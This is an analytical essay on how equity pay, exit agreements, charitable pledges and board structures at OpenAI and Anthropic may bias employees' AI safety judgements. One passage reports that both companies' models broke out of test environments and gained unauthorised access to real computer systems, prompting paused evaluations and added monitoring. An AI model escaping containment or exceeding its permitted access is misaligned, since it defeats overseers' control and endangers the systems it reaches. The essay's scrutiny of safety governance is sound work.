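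The release did allow her to give information to government agencies and exercise legally protected rights. These exceptions helped employees who had seen something illegal, but did much less for those who wanted to warn the public about a lawful product launch they thought was dangerous.

OpenAI also had other ways to put pressure on former staff. When one departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company sent him new documents saying that anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years. The units contract allowed OpenAI to buy out a former employee at a fair market price at any time, ending their share in later growth. OpenAI could also remove a holder and then reduce their units to zero if it decided in good faith that their membership seriously harmed its interests.

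Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability, according to Futurism. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to say it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

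A financial motive can't explain this choice. It is also a rare case in which an employee has roughly estimated the financial cost of being able to speak. Other departing employees faced the same choice, and most signed.

Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and released people from it, unless the promise was mutual, NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the release covered a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his units, though he had expected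 to lose them when he refused to sign.

The threat to cancel units could have worked even if, as OpenAI states, it never cancelled any. If nearly everyone signs, the company has little reason to cancel units.

How much Altman knew is still disputed. His signature is on the 2023 contract that contains clause 7.5(c), though he may have signed it without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about it, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief that 12 former OpenAI employees filed in Musk's lawsuit. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have had his own financial interest.

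In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from warning the public about risks that are not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four things:

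1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The wording of the first request is broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancelled units. (Later proposals for laws and contracts take up several of these points.)

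Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to use his own name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company's shares trade publicly. This is what one would expect if staff feared losing equity that they could cash out only through their employer. But five people are far too few to show that this was the reason, and the two companies' policies differed in other ways.

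### Leaving over safety

Several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in the same months. Jan Leike, who had led its team on long-term risks with Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Kokotajlo that nearly half of the staff who once worked on such risks had left by August 2024. Some may have left for other reasons, but departures like these could make the remaining staff less worried on average, even if no one changed their mind.

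Employees can keep a financial stake in a company after they resign. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who left to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up vested equity, which made up a huge part of his net worth. Someone in that position may hesitate to damage their former employer.

More resignations followed in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week in February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

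The clearest recent case of someone forfeiting equity is Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry, saying that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares start to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

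The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but a hypothetical grant shows what leaving early can cost. If an employee joined with $4 million of RSUs vesting over four years, with a six-month cliff, she would get nothing if she quit after four months and $500,000, an eighth of the grant, if she stayed two more. Those two months would be worth $250,000 each, compared with about $83,000 for each month after the cliff. Coxon left when a short delay would have paid most, so his equity clearly didn't keep him there.

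His case is less simple than the announcement suggests, because he still had equity in OpenAI. He also criticised OpenAI, which could only have reduced the value of those shares, but owning them may have made it financially easier for him to give up his shares in the other company.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of rivals, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere about the danger, but it doesn't show that employees' shares led the company to take a risk.

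### Staying and objecting

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described him as believing Anthropic was trying its best but adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that a second current employee agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this public support as the main difference from earlier resignations, when colleagues who stayed had not publicly endorsed the warnings.

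Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing at the time. Economic theory predicts that a selfish employee with unvested shares will keep quiet if speaking carries even a small risk of dismissal, so either Hubinger was not acting selfishly or he thought the risk was close to zero. The second is plausible because Anthropic's own leaders say that AI could be catastrophic, and an employee who repeats this general warning may be quite safe from dismissal.

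It would be harder to oppose a particular release that colleagues were counting on. Hubinger's post didn't oppose one, so it doesn't show how freely Anthropic's staff can object to a specific decision when changing it would cost the company money.

He may have stayed because he believes he can reduce the danger more from inside, or his shares may make that belief more attractive. His public estimate of over 10% at least makes it unlikely that equity has persuaded him that AI is safe. Like the researchers Sun interviewed, he describes a serious danger and continues to work at the company.

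### Brockman's journal and Altman's other investments

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in California in the spring of 2026, produced unusually direct evidence about executives' finances. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Local News Matters reported that he acknowledged paying nothing for it. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, he would lose about $3 billion on paper.

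Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about a 2017 entry in his private journal, which read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time, and its founders were having intense discussions about how to raise more money.

Brockman's private note is better evidence of his motives than a public statement would be, because he had no reason to impress or mislead anyone when he wrote it. It shows that he was thinking about personal wealth while the founders were debating OpenAI's structure, but not that wealth decided the matter. OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donations were likely to provide, and a person can want to become rich and also believe that a for-profit company is the best way to pursue a mission. The lawyers also chose the entry because it helped their case.

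The journal does not bear directly on whether Brockman would release an unsafe model, because in 2017 OpenAI had no chatbot to release and he did not yet have $30 billion at stake. Evidence on that question would have to come from messages about a specific safety decision, written after his financial stake had become large.

Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested, Axios reported. An executive with such investments can gain from a contract that OpenAI signs even if OpenAI's own value does not change, so counting only executives' shares in their employer can miss part of their financial stake.

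Musk, who brought the case, had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later founded a competitor, xAI. He asked for up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Any of these could have weakened xAI's rival. That is a good reason to be sceptical of his lawyers' interpretation, though it does not change what Brockman wrote or how much he owned.

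The 12 former employees who filed the brief in 2025 are harder to dismiss on financial grounds. They objected to OpenAI's plan to remove its non-profit parent from control, even though the restructuring was likely to increase the value of any units they still held. However, Markov and others may by then have had shares in competitors, which would have given them a financial reason to object.

### Safety decisions that cost shareholders money

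Companies sometimes accept delays for safety reasons, so equity does not always determine what they do. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, by its own account partly because it feared speeding up an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023.

The delay may have cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, but nobody could have known that in the summer of 2022. The company was small, and its employees' options were worth a tiny fraction of their current value. Their restraint then is weak evidence of what they would accept with an average of $42.9 million at stake.

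A more recent example came in the summer of 2026, when the financial stakes were much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, even though they were preparing to list their shares.

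The pauses may not have delayed any product. A one-month delay to all of Anthropic's future income, discounted at 15% a year, would have reduced the company's value by about 1.2%, or $11 billion at its spring valuation. But another escape shortly before the listing might have cost shareholders more. An employee who cared only about her shares could therefore have supported the pauses, so they don't show that anyone put safety ahead of money.

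*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in development after Coxon's resignation. A slowdown that applied to everyone would cost each company much less than stopping alone, because customers couldn't move to a faster rival. It might also protect the companies already in the lead. The call is consistent with sincere concern, but a better test of that concern would be whether a company delayed a profitable model while its competitors carried on, with staff who knew what the delay would cost them.

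Even then, it would be hard to know what the staff thought. Managers usually make these decisions, and an employee who doesn't complain about a delay may support it, or may dislike it and see no point in arguing.

### Objections that nobody hears about

Outsiders can't tell from public resignations whether equity keeps many worried employees quiet or hardly any, because they don't know how many were worried. Suppose ten researchers resign in protest at each of two companies over a release they think is reckless. If 20 researchers at the first company and 500 at the second thought the release was reckless, then half of the worried staff spoke up at the first and only 2% did at the second.

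If equity works as its critics fear, it mainly keeps employees quiet, and employees who stay quiet rarely appear in news reports. OpenAI's exit papers made this silence harder to detect, because people who signed them could not say that they had. We know about Kokotajlo's choice because he refused to sign. The people who speak may also be braver, more worried or better able to afford the loss than the typical employee, who might respond to the same stake quite differently.

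The public may not hear about successful objections either. If a researcher with $10 million of shares persuades her manager to fix a dangerous fault before launch, the company may never mention it. The known disputes could therefore make employees look either more or less independent than they are.

Companies could use their own records to test whether unvested equity keeps worried safety staff from leaving. If it does, resignations among safety staff should be rare just before a large vesting date or tender offer and more common just after it, and this pattern should be stronger among people with larger stakes. Coxon left two months before his first shares were due to vest. Companies could check how many other safety researchers waited until their shares vested before resigning.

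## Pledges to give the shares away

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested. Many of his former colleagues have kept theirs and promised to give part of them to charity. Giving shares away reduces an employee's financial stake in the company, which may reduce her conflict of interest. The effect depends largely on how binding the promise is and on what the charity does with the shares.

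### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Dario Amodei discussed the pledge in a January 2026 essay and argued there that rich people have an obligation to help stop AI from concentrating wealth so much that it will "break society".

The pledge is now worth more than five times as much as it was that month, although the percentage promised has not increased. Fore cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder. In the spring, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* used a company valuation of $380 billion. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the $58.90 share price from the last private funding round. The founders held about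 1.69 billion shares before the listing, so their 80% pledge is worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price.

| Basis | 80% of each founder's stake | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes estimate, January 2026 | $3.0 billion | $21 billion |
| $380 billion valuation, spring 2026 | $5.4 billion | $38 billion |
| $58.90 a share, October 2026 | $11.3 billion | $79 billion |
| $83 a share, November 2026 | $16.0 billion | $112 billion |

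The founders made their pledges publicly, but the pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and the lock-up stops them from giving away most of the pledged shares soon.

Other rich people have been slow to keep similar promises. Fore notes that, according to critics, most signatories of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their wealth, have not yet done so. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first, but he expects Anthropic's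 donors to keep their pledges eventually because he can't see what else they would do with so much money.

Even a founder who gives the full 80% would keep about $4 billion in shares at the offer price, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $400 million. He could also keep his say in controlling the company. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Sataua explains that each founder has a say in how to use it as long as he keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he had at the listing.

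### Staff gifts and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, according to Canelakes. Pollard reports that the company works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account. Once the provider owns the shares, the gift is legally complete and the employee can't take them back, but can still recommend which charities receive the money. An employee who has only said they will donate shares next year still owns them.

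A completed gift may not reach working charities for a long time. The law does not require donor-advised funds to pay out anything in a given year, so an employee could transfer shares in 2027 and recommend her first grant in 2040. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier generations of donors did, but he has a commercial interest in their accounts.

TechCrunch used a share price of $95 to estimate the value of the staff pledges and of Anthropic's matching gifts and charitable fund. The table recalculates those estimates at the offer price and adds the founders' pledge.

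| Commitment | Value at $83 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Statement of intent, which they can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Irrevocable only once a charity or donor-advised fund owns the shares |
| Company match on staff pledges | $46 billion | Set out in plan documents that Anthropic filed |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares already in the fund, which Anthropic owns |

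These commitments total about $249 billion, or 18% of the company based on June's share count. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). But nearly half of the total is a pledge the founders can revoke, and more than a quarter is in a fund that remains part of the company and has no timetable for payouts.

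Staff pledges average $3.8 million per employee, about 9% of the average $42.9 million that employees hold in options and RSUs. Some individuals have pledged far more than the average.

Anthropic matches donated shares much more generously for employees who joined early. Its job listings in 2022 reportedly offered to add three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of their grant. By 2025 its careers page offered one for one on up to a quarter, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. Canelakes reports that both ratios appear in the plan documents, with the higher one for longer-serving staff.

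Someone with a $10 million grant on the old terms could give $5 million and have the company add $15 million, so her charities would get $20 million, twice the value of the whole grant. On the newer terms, the company would match at most $2.5 million, and her charities would get $5 million. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate.

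Anthropic issues new shares to fund the match, which dilutes other shareholders. At TechCrunch's estimate, the match would require about 560 million shares, or 3% of the fully diluted total. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

Charities that receive these shares gain little influence over Anthropic. The company pays the match in Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements, filed with the prospectus, that let Dario Amodei cast the votes of two charitable shareholders. A charity that thought the company was taking reckless risks could sell such shares but couldn't vote them against Amodei.

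### OpenAI's long wait

Employees of a private company usually need its permission to donate or sell their shares. OpenAI went years without allowing donations. In November 2025, it told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could donate again.

OpenAI told staff that a donation round would follow its share sale to SoftBank, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). A source told The Verge that the company was about 18 months late in keeping its promise. The source found the delay especially worrying because OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity to attract recruits.

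Employees also had little time to decide how much to give and on what terms. The Verge reported that the deadline was much shorter than the minimum that US securities rules set for other ways of cashing out shares. A short deadline is a particular problem for gifts because employees can't get shares back if they give too many, and they may wait years for another chance if they miss the deadline.

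The delay did not necessarily cost charities money. SoftBank bought staff shares when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion. By October 2025 the valuation was $500 billion, so the same shares were probably worth far more when staff could donate them. But the price could have fallen instead, and employees who wanted to give up part of their stake had to keep it in the meantime. Google and Meta staff don't have this problem because their companies' shares are publicly traded.

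### Giving away half of $10 million

Lena, a hypothetical employee, owns $10 million of vested shares in a listed AI company. She paid almost nothing for them and has held them for more than a year. She irrevocably gives half to a donor-advised fund, which keeps the shares, and sells the other half within the next few years.

The gift lowers her US taxes in two ways. She owes no tax on the gain in the donated shares, and she can deduct their value on the day of the gift, $5 million. Her deduction for donated shares can't exceed 30% of her income in any year, but she can use what is left over in the following five years. Suppose she pays a flat 40% tax and has no income apart from the sale. If the price stays the same, she sells her half for $5 million, deducts $1.5 million, and pays $1.4 million in tax on the remaining $3.5 million.

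| | Price halves | Price unchanged | Price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares she kept, before tax | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Her tax | $0.7 million | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| What she keeps after tax | $1.8 million | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Charitable account | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| What she would keep if she gave nothing | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |

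If the share price doesn't change, the $5 million gift costs her only $2.4 million, because she would have paid the rest in tax. Her private stake therefore falls by 40%, even though she gave away half her shares. A 10% drop in the share price would now cost her $360,000 after tax instead of $600,000.

If the fund had sold its shares on the day it received them and held cash, the charitable account would contain $5 million in all three columns. If Lena had pledged half her shares instead of donating them, she would still own all of them. If the price then doubled, keeping her pledge would mean giving away $10 million of shares, and she could decide that $5 million was generous enough.

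### Whether giving removes the conflict

The gift does reduce Lena's selfish reason to oppose a delay. If a delay cuts the share price by 10%, it must lower her own risk of death by 2.5 percentage points for her to break even, compared with 4.2 points without the gift.

But Lena presumably cares what happens to the charitable account too. Let W be the value of her shares, f the fraction she gives, m the company's match per dollar given, and a the value to her of a charitable dollar compared with a dollar of her own. Ignoring tax, and assuming that the fund keeps the shares, her interest in the share price after the gift is

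W × [(1 − f) + a × f × (1 + m)]

This is smaller than W only if a × (1 + m) is less than 1. With a 3-to-1 match, a would have to be below 0.25. Someone with so low a value of a has no charitable reason to give, because the four charitable dollars produced by each dollar she gave up would together be worth less than a dollar to her. Anyone who donates because she values what the money will do therefore cares about the share price at least as much as she did before. This conclusion still holds when tax is included, although the threshold changes.

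For example, suppose Lena qualifies for the old match and the company adds $15 million to her $5 million gift. A 10% fall in the share price would now cost her $500,000 before tax and her charities $2 million. If she cares equally about her own losses and the charities', a safety delay that causes such a fall looks two and a half times as expensive to her as it did when she owned all the shares herself.

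Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could give employees another charitable reason to want a high share price. The board may add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. The fund started with 5%, so a 50% rise would roughly double the fund's value if the board uses this power.

The formula treats giving as a purchase, but people also give out of duty or because they promised to. Such a donor might hand over the shares and give little thought to their price afterwards. Wanting money for others also differs in an important way from wanting it for oneself. A donor who hopes to save children from malaria has no reason to accept a serious risk of a disaster that would kill the same children. If she judges the danger correctly, her charitable motive gives her a reason to support the delay.

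But she may judge it incorrectly. A good cause can encourage motivated reasoning just as a house or an early retirement can, and the bias may be harder to notice because she isn't doing anything she would be ashamed of. She also can't tell herself that she is only doing it for the money, an excuse that may have helped some agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment keep their own opinions. None of their experiments involved money for charity, so this is only a guess.

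Selling the donated shares would largely solve the problem. If the fund moves the $20 million into a broad mix of investments, Lena's charities no longer depend on one company, and wanting them to succeed no longer gives her a stake in it. An employee who gives a quarter of her shares to a fund that sells them immediately may have less of a conflict than one who gives half to a fund that keeps them. Until the lock-up loosens, most Anthropic staff can't make either kind of gift with the bulk of their shares.

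Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their entire Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit still owns the shares, Anthropic's success would give it more money for the causes it supports.

### Safety groups and their donors

Anthropic staff know many people at nonprofits that study the dangers of AI, and are likely to fund some of these nonprofits. Several of the groups test AI models, review companies' safety claims or campaign for regulation, so they may have to criticise the company that made their donors rich.

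The sums could be large relative to existing funding for AI safety. Staff pledges and the match come to about $66 billion at the offer price. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker and one of the largest funders of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014. If a tenth of the $66 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $6.6 billion.

Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million gets $6 million of it from the donor-advised funds of Anthropic employees. The group finds a serious fault in a new Anthropic model, and publishing the finding would lower the company's share price by 10%. If the funds still hold shares and cut their grants in proportion, the group loses $600,000. If donors who provide a third of the $6 million are offended and stop giving, it loses $2 million. The funds could prevent the first loss by selling their shares beforehand,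 but the second depends on the donors' goodwill.

Anthropic's latest safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit might own no Anthropic shares but still depend too heavily on shareholders' donations to risk offending them.

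Critics expect the money to favour groups that suit the company. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and warned that groups which took the money would lose credibility with the public. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A grantmaker could also turn PauseAI down because it thinks a pause is unachievable or a bad idea. But a funder may have formed that opinion among friends and colleagues it shares with the companies, in which case the companies' critics would still lack funding.

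Karnofsky has argued for measures that make companies safer without slowing them down, because he expects companies to adopt more of them. Donors who agree could fund research that Anthropic finds useful, sincerely believing that it does the most good, and leave people with much smaller budgets to argue for slowing down.

Employees' political donations are some evidence that they sometimes support things that are inconvenient for the company. According to Transformer, Anthropic staff had given $401,250 by March 2026 to the campaigns of four politicians, some of whom favour AI safety regulation. Regulation might cost Anthropic money, but it might also hurt less careful rivals more. Anthropic itself has given $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

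Nonprofits have responded differently to the risk. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

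Coefficient Giving has responded to worries about concentrated funding by saying that AI safety needs more donors. It admits that it provides a large part of the field's money and has asked others to "correct our blind spots". With more donors, a group would depend less on any one of them. However, a thousand donors who work for the same company, own the same shares and read the same arguments are less independent than a thousand donors without those ties.

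Some nonprofits connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had relied on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that, unlike FTX money, donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to depend too heavily on one funder.

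Charities can depend on the money before it arrives. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future. A malaria charity that expands because of this expectation may have to cut back if Anthropic's share price falls, but it has no role in judging whether the company's models are safe. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has strongly criticised effective altruism, would be enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than global health. He also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is risky unless the whole industry faces outside accountability.

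Others object to donors choosing the recipients at all. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies argues that the public, not AI companies, should define the companies' altruistic mandate. Her objection applies even if the gift is irrevocable and the fund sells every share, because the donor still recommends who gets the money.

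A group that refuses employees' money can still be partly dependent on AI wealth. The publisher of Transformer accepts no donations from frontier AI companies or their staff, but the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose founders were among Anthropic's early investors.

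## Rules that would separate pay from safety judgements

Employees choose whether to sell or donate their shares, so a company can't count on the people who judge its models to have small stakes. Rules could limit who may hold shares while judging a risk, give votes to people with no financial stake in the company, or protect staff who speak up. Accountants, judges and drug regulators already work under similar rules.

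### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The most direct proposal is to pay cash, with no equity, to the people who judge risk. Today they usually receive equity like other employees, so a warning that delays a release can cost them money.

Even an AI company short of cash could probably pay its risk evaluators in cash instead of equity, because few employees judge risk for a living. If 50 evaluators each receive $600,000 of equity a year, replacing it with cash would cost $30 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, more than 4,000 times as much. Replacing equity for all 5,300 employees would cost far more, about $8 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million each. A company could still raise that money by selling new shares to investors, which would dilute the existing owners about as much as giving the shares to staff.

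It may be harder to find evaluators willing to accept cash instead of equity. Ana's $400,000 grant grew to $16.6 million, and an evaluator who had taken $400,000 in cash would have missed nearly all of that. Researchers who care about safety but also want to become rich might choose a different job. The company could pay evaluators more, or invest the money for them in a broad fund, but neither is likely to match the shares of a company that grows fortyfold. The people who still wanted the job would tend to care less about money, which some supporters of the idea would welcome.

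A salary can bias people too. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents on a flat fee were about as biased as those who gained from the price. Evaluators paid in cash don't lose money when the share price falls, but they can still fear dismissal. To address that fear among federal judges, the US Constitution gives them tenure for life and forbids Congress to cut their pay. An AI company could give evaluators a little of this protection by guaranteeing them two years' salary if it dismisses them.

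A subtler objection is that evaluators should have as much money at stake as their colleagues, who may then respect their warnings more and see them as insiders rather than outside inspectors. This could matter in a company where people ignore warnings from those they distrust. But if a company believes an evaluator only when her warnings could lose her money, that distrust is a bigger problem than how she is paid, and the company would do better to decide in advance which test results will stop a release.

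A cash rule must also define who judges risk. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses each model, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Paying only the internal group in cash would not change the incentives of the people who can overrule it. It would also not affect shares that an evaluator already owned when she moved into the job, unless she had to sell them.

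### Auditors without shares

A company could instead take some of the judgement away from its own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims, using confidential documents, staff interviews and access to the models. Lead auditors would be barred from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and others on the audit would have to disclose any they hold. People moving between the companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

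An auditor who owns $50,000 of Anthropic shares has a direct holding. If she instead has $50,000 in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in Anthropic, she has an indirect holding of $1,000, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price costs her $100. US rules for accountants make a similar distinction. An accounting firm isn't independent if anyone on the audit team, or a close relative of theirs, directly owns even one share in the client, but indirect holdings count only if they are large enough to matter.

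A ban on direct holdings would miss some conflicts of interest. Google owns part of Anthropic, so an auditor with a lot of Google shares could have a large indirect stake in it. An auditor of OpenAI might own shares in Anthropic and gain from a harsh verdict. Disclosure is supposed to reveal such cases.

The ban would also exclude some of the best-qualified people. Many experts on how frontier AI companies operate used to work at one and still hold its equity. A former OpenAI researcher may be unable to sell her shares until OpenAI lets her into a tender offer, so the company would have some influence over whether she could lead an audit of it.

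Shares may not be an auditor's main conflict. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to favour it even if she owns no shares. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. Those in the new system were far less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

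The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from how auditors were paid. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence that the choice and payment of auditors matter. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or might carry out the audits, so they have an interest in more auditing.

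Companies might object to the cost of outside reviews and the risk of leaks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper also warns that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, although staff in other industries have sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers.

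An honest audit may still not change what a company does. In the least demanding of the three approaches that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place but does not delay anything, whatever the reviewer finds. A shareholder in the company would still decide whether the findings justify a delay.

### Anthropic's trustees and staff votes

Anthropic has separated some voting power from financial interest. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's board and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The listing added two more kinds of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits.

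| Who votes | What they decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees, through one Class T share | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| Founders, through one Class F share | Hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have been left in the group for 90 days |
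| Other staff, through Class E shares | Vote on a few specified matters | No say in ordinary shareholder votes |
| Public shareholders, through Class A shares | Share the remaining 49.9% | The founders can outvote them whenever most founders agree |

If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the way the public votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders therefore decide those matters only when the founders are divided.

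If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought was dangerous, they couldn't cancel the release. They could ask the directors to intervene and, if the directors refused, replace up to four of them. The new majority could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, and a company can launch a model in a day. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

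The trustees' independence also does not extend to the directors they appoint. Chris Liddell, who bought 60,240 shares at the listing, appears to hold one of the board seats that the trust fills, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). He paid about $5 million, so a 10% fall in the price would cost him about $500,000. The rule for trustees could be extended to these directors, but experienced executives might then be harder to recruit.

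A vacant board seat can weaken the trust further. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so its directors had three of the six votes. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

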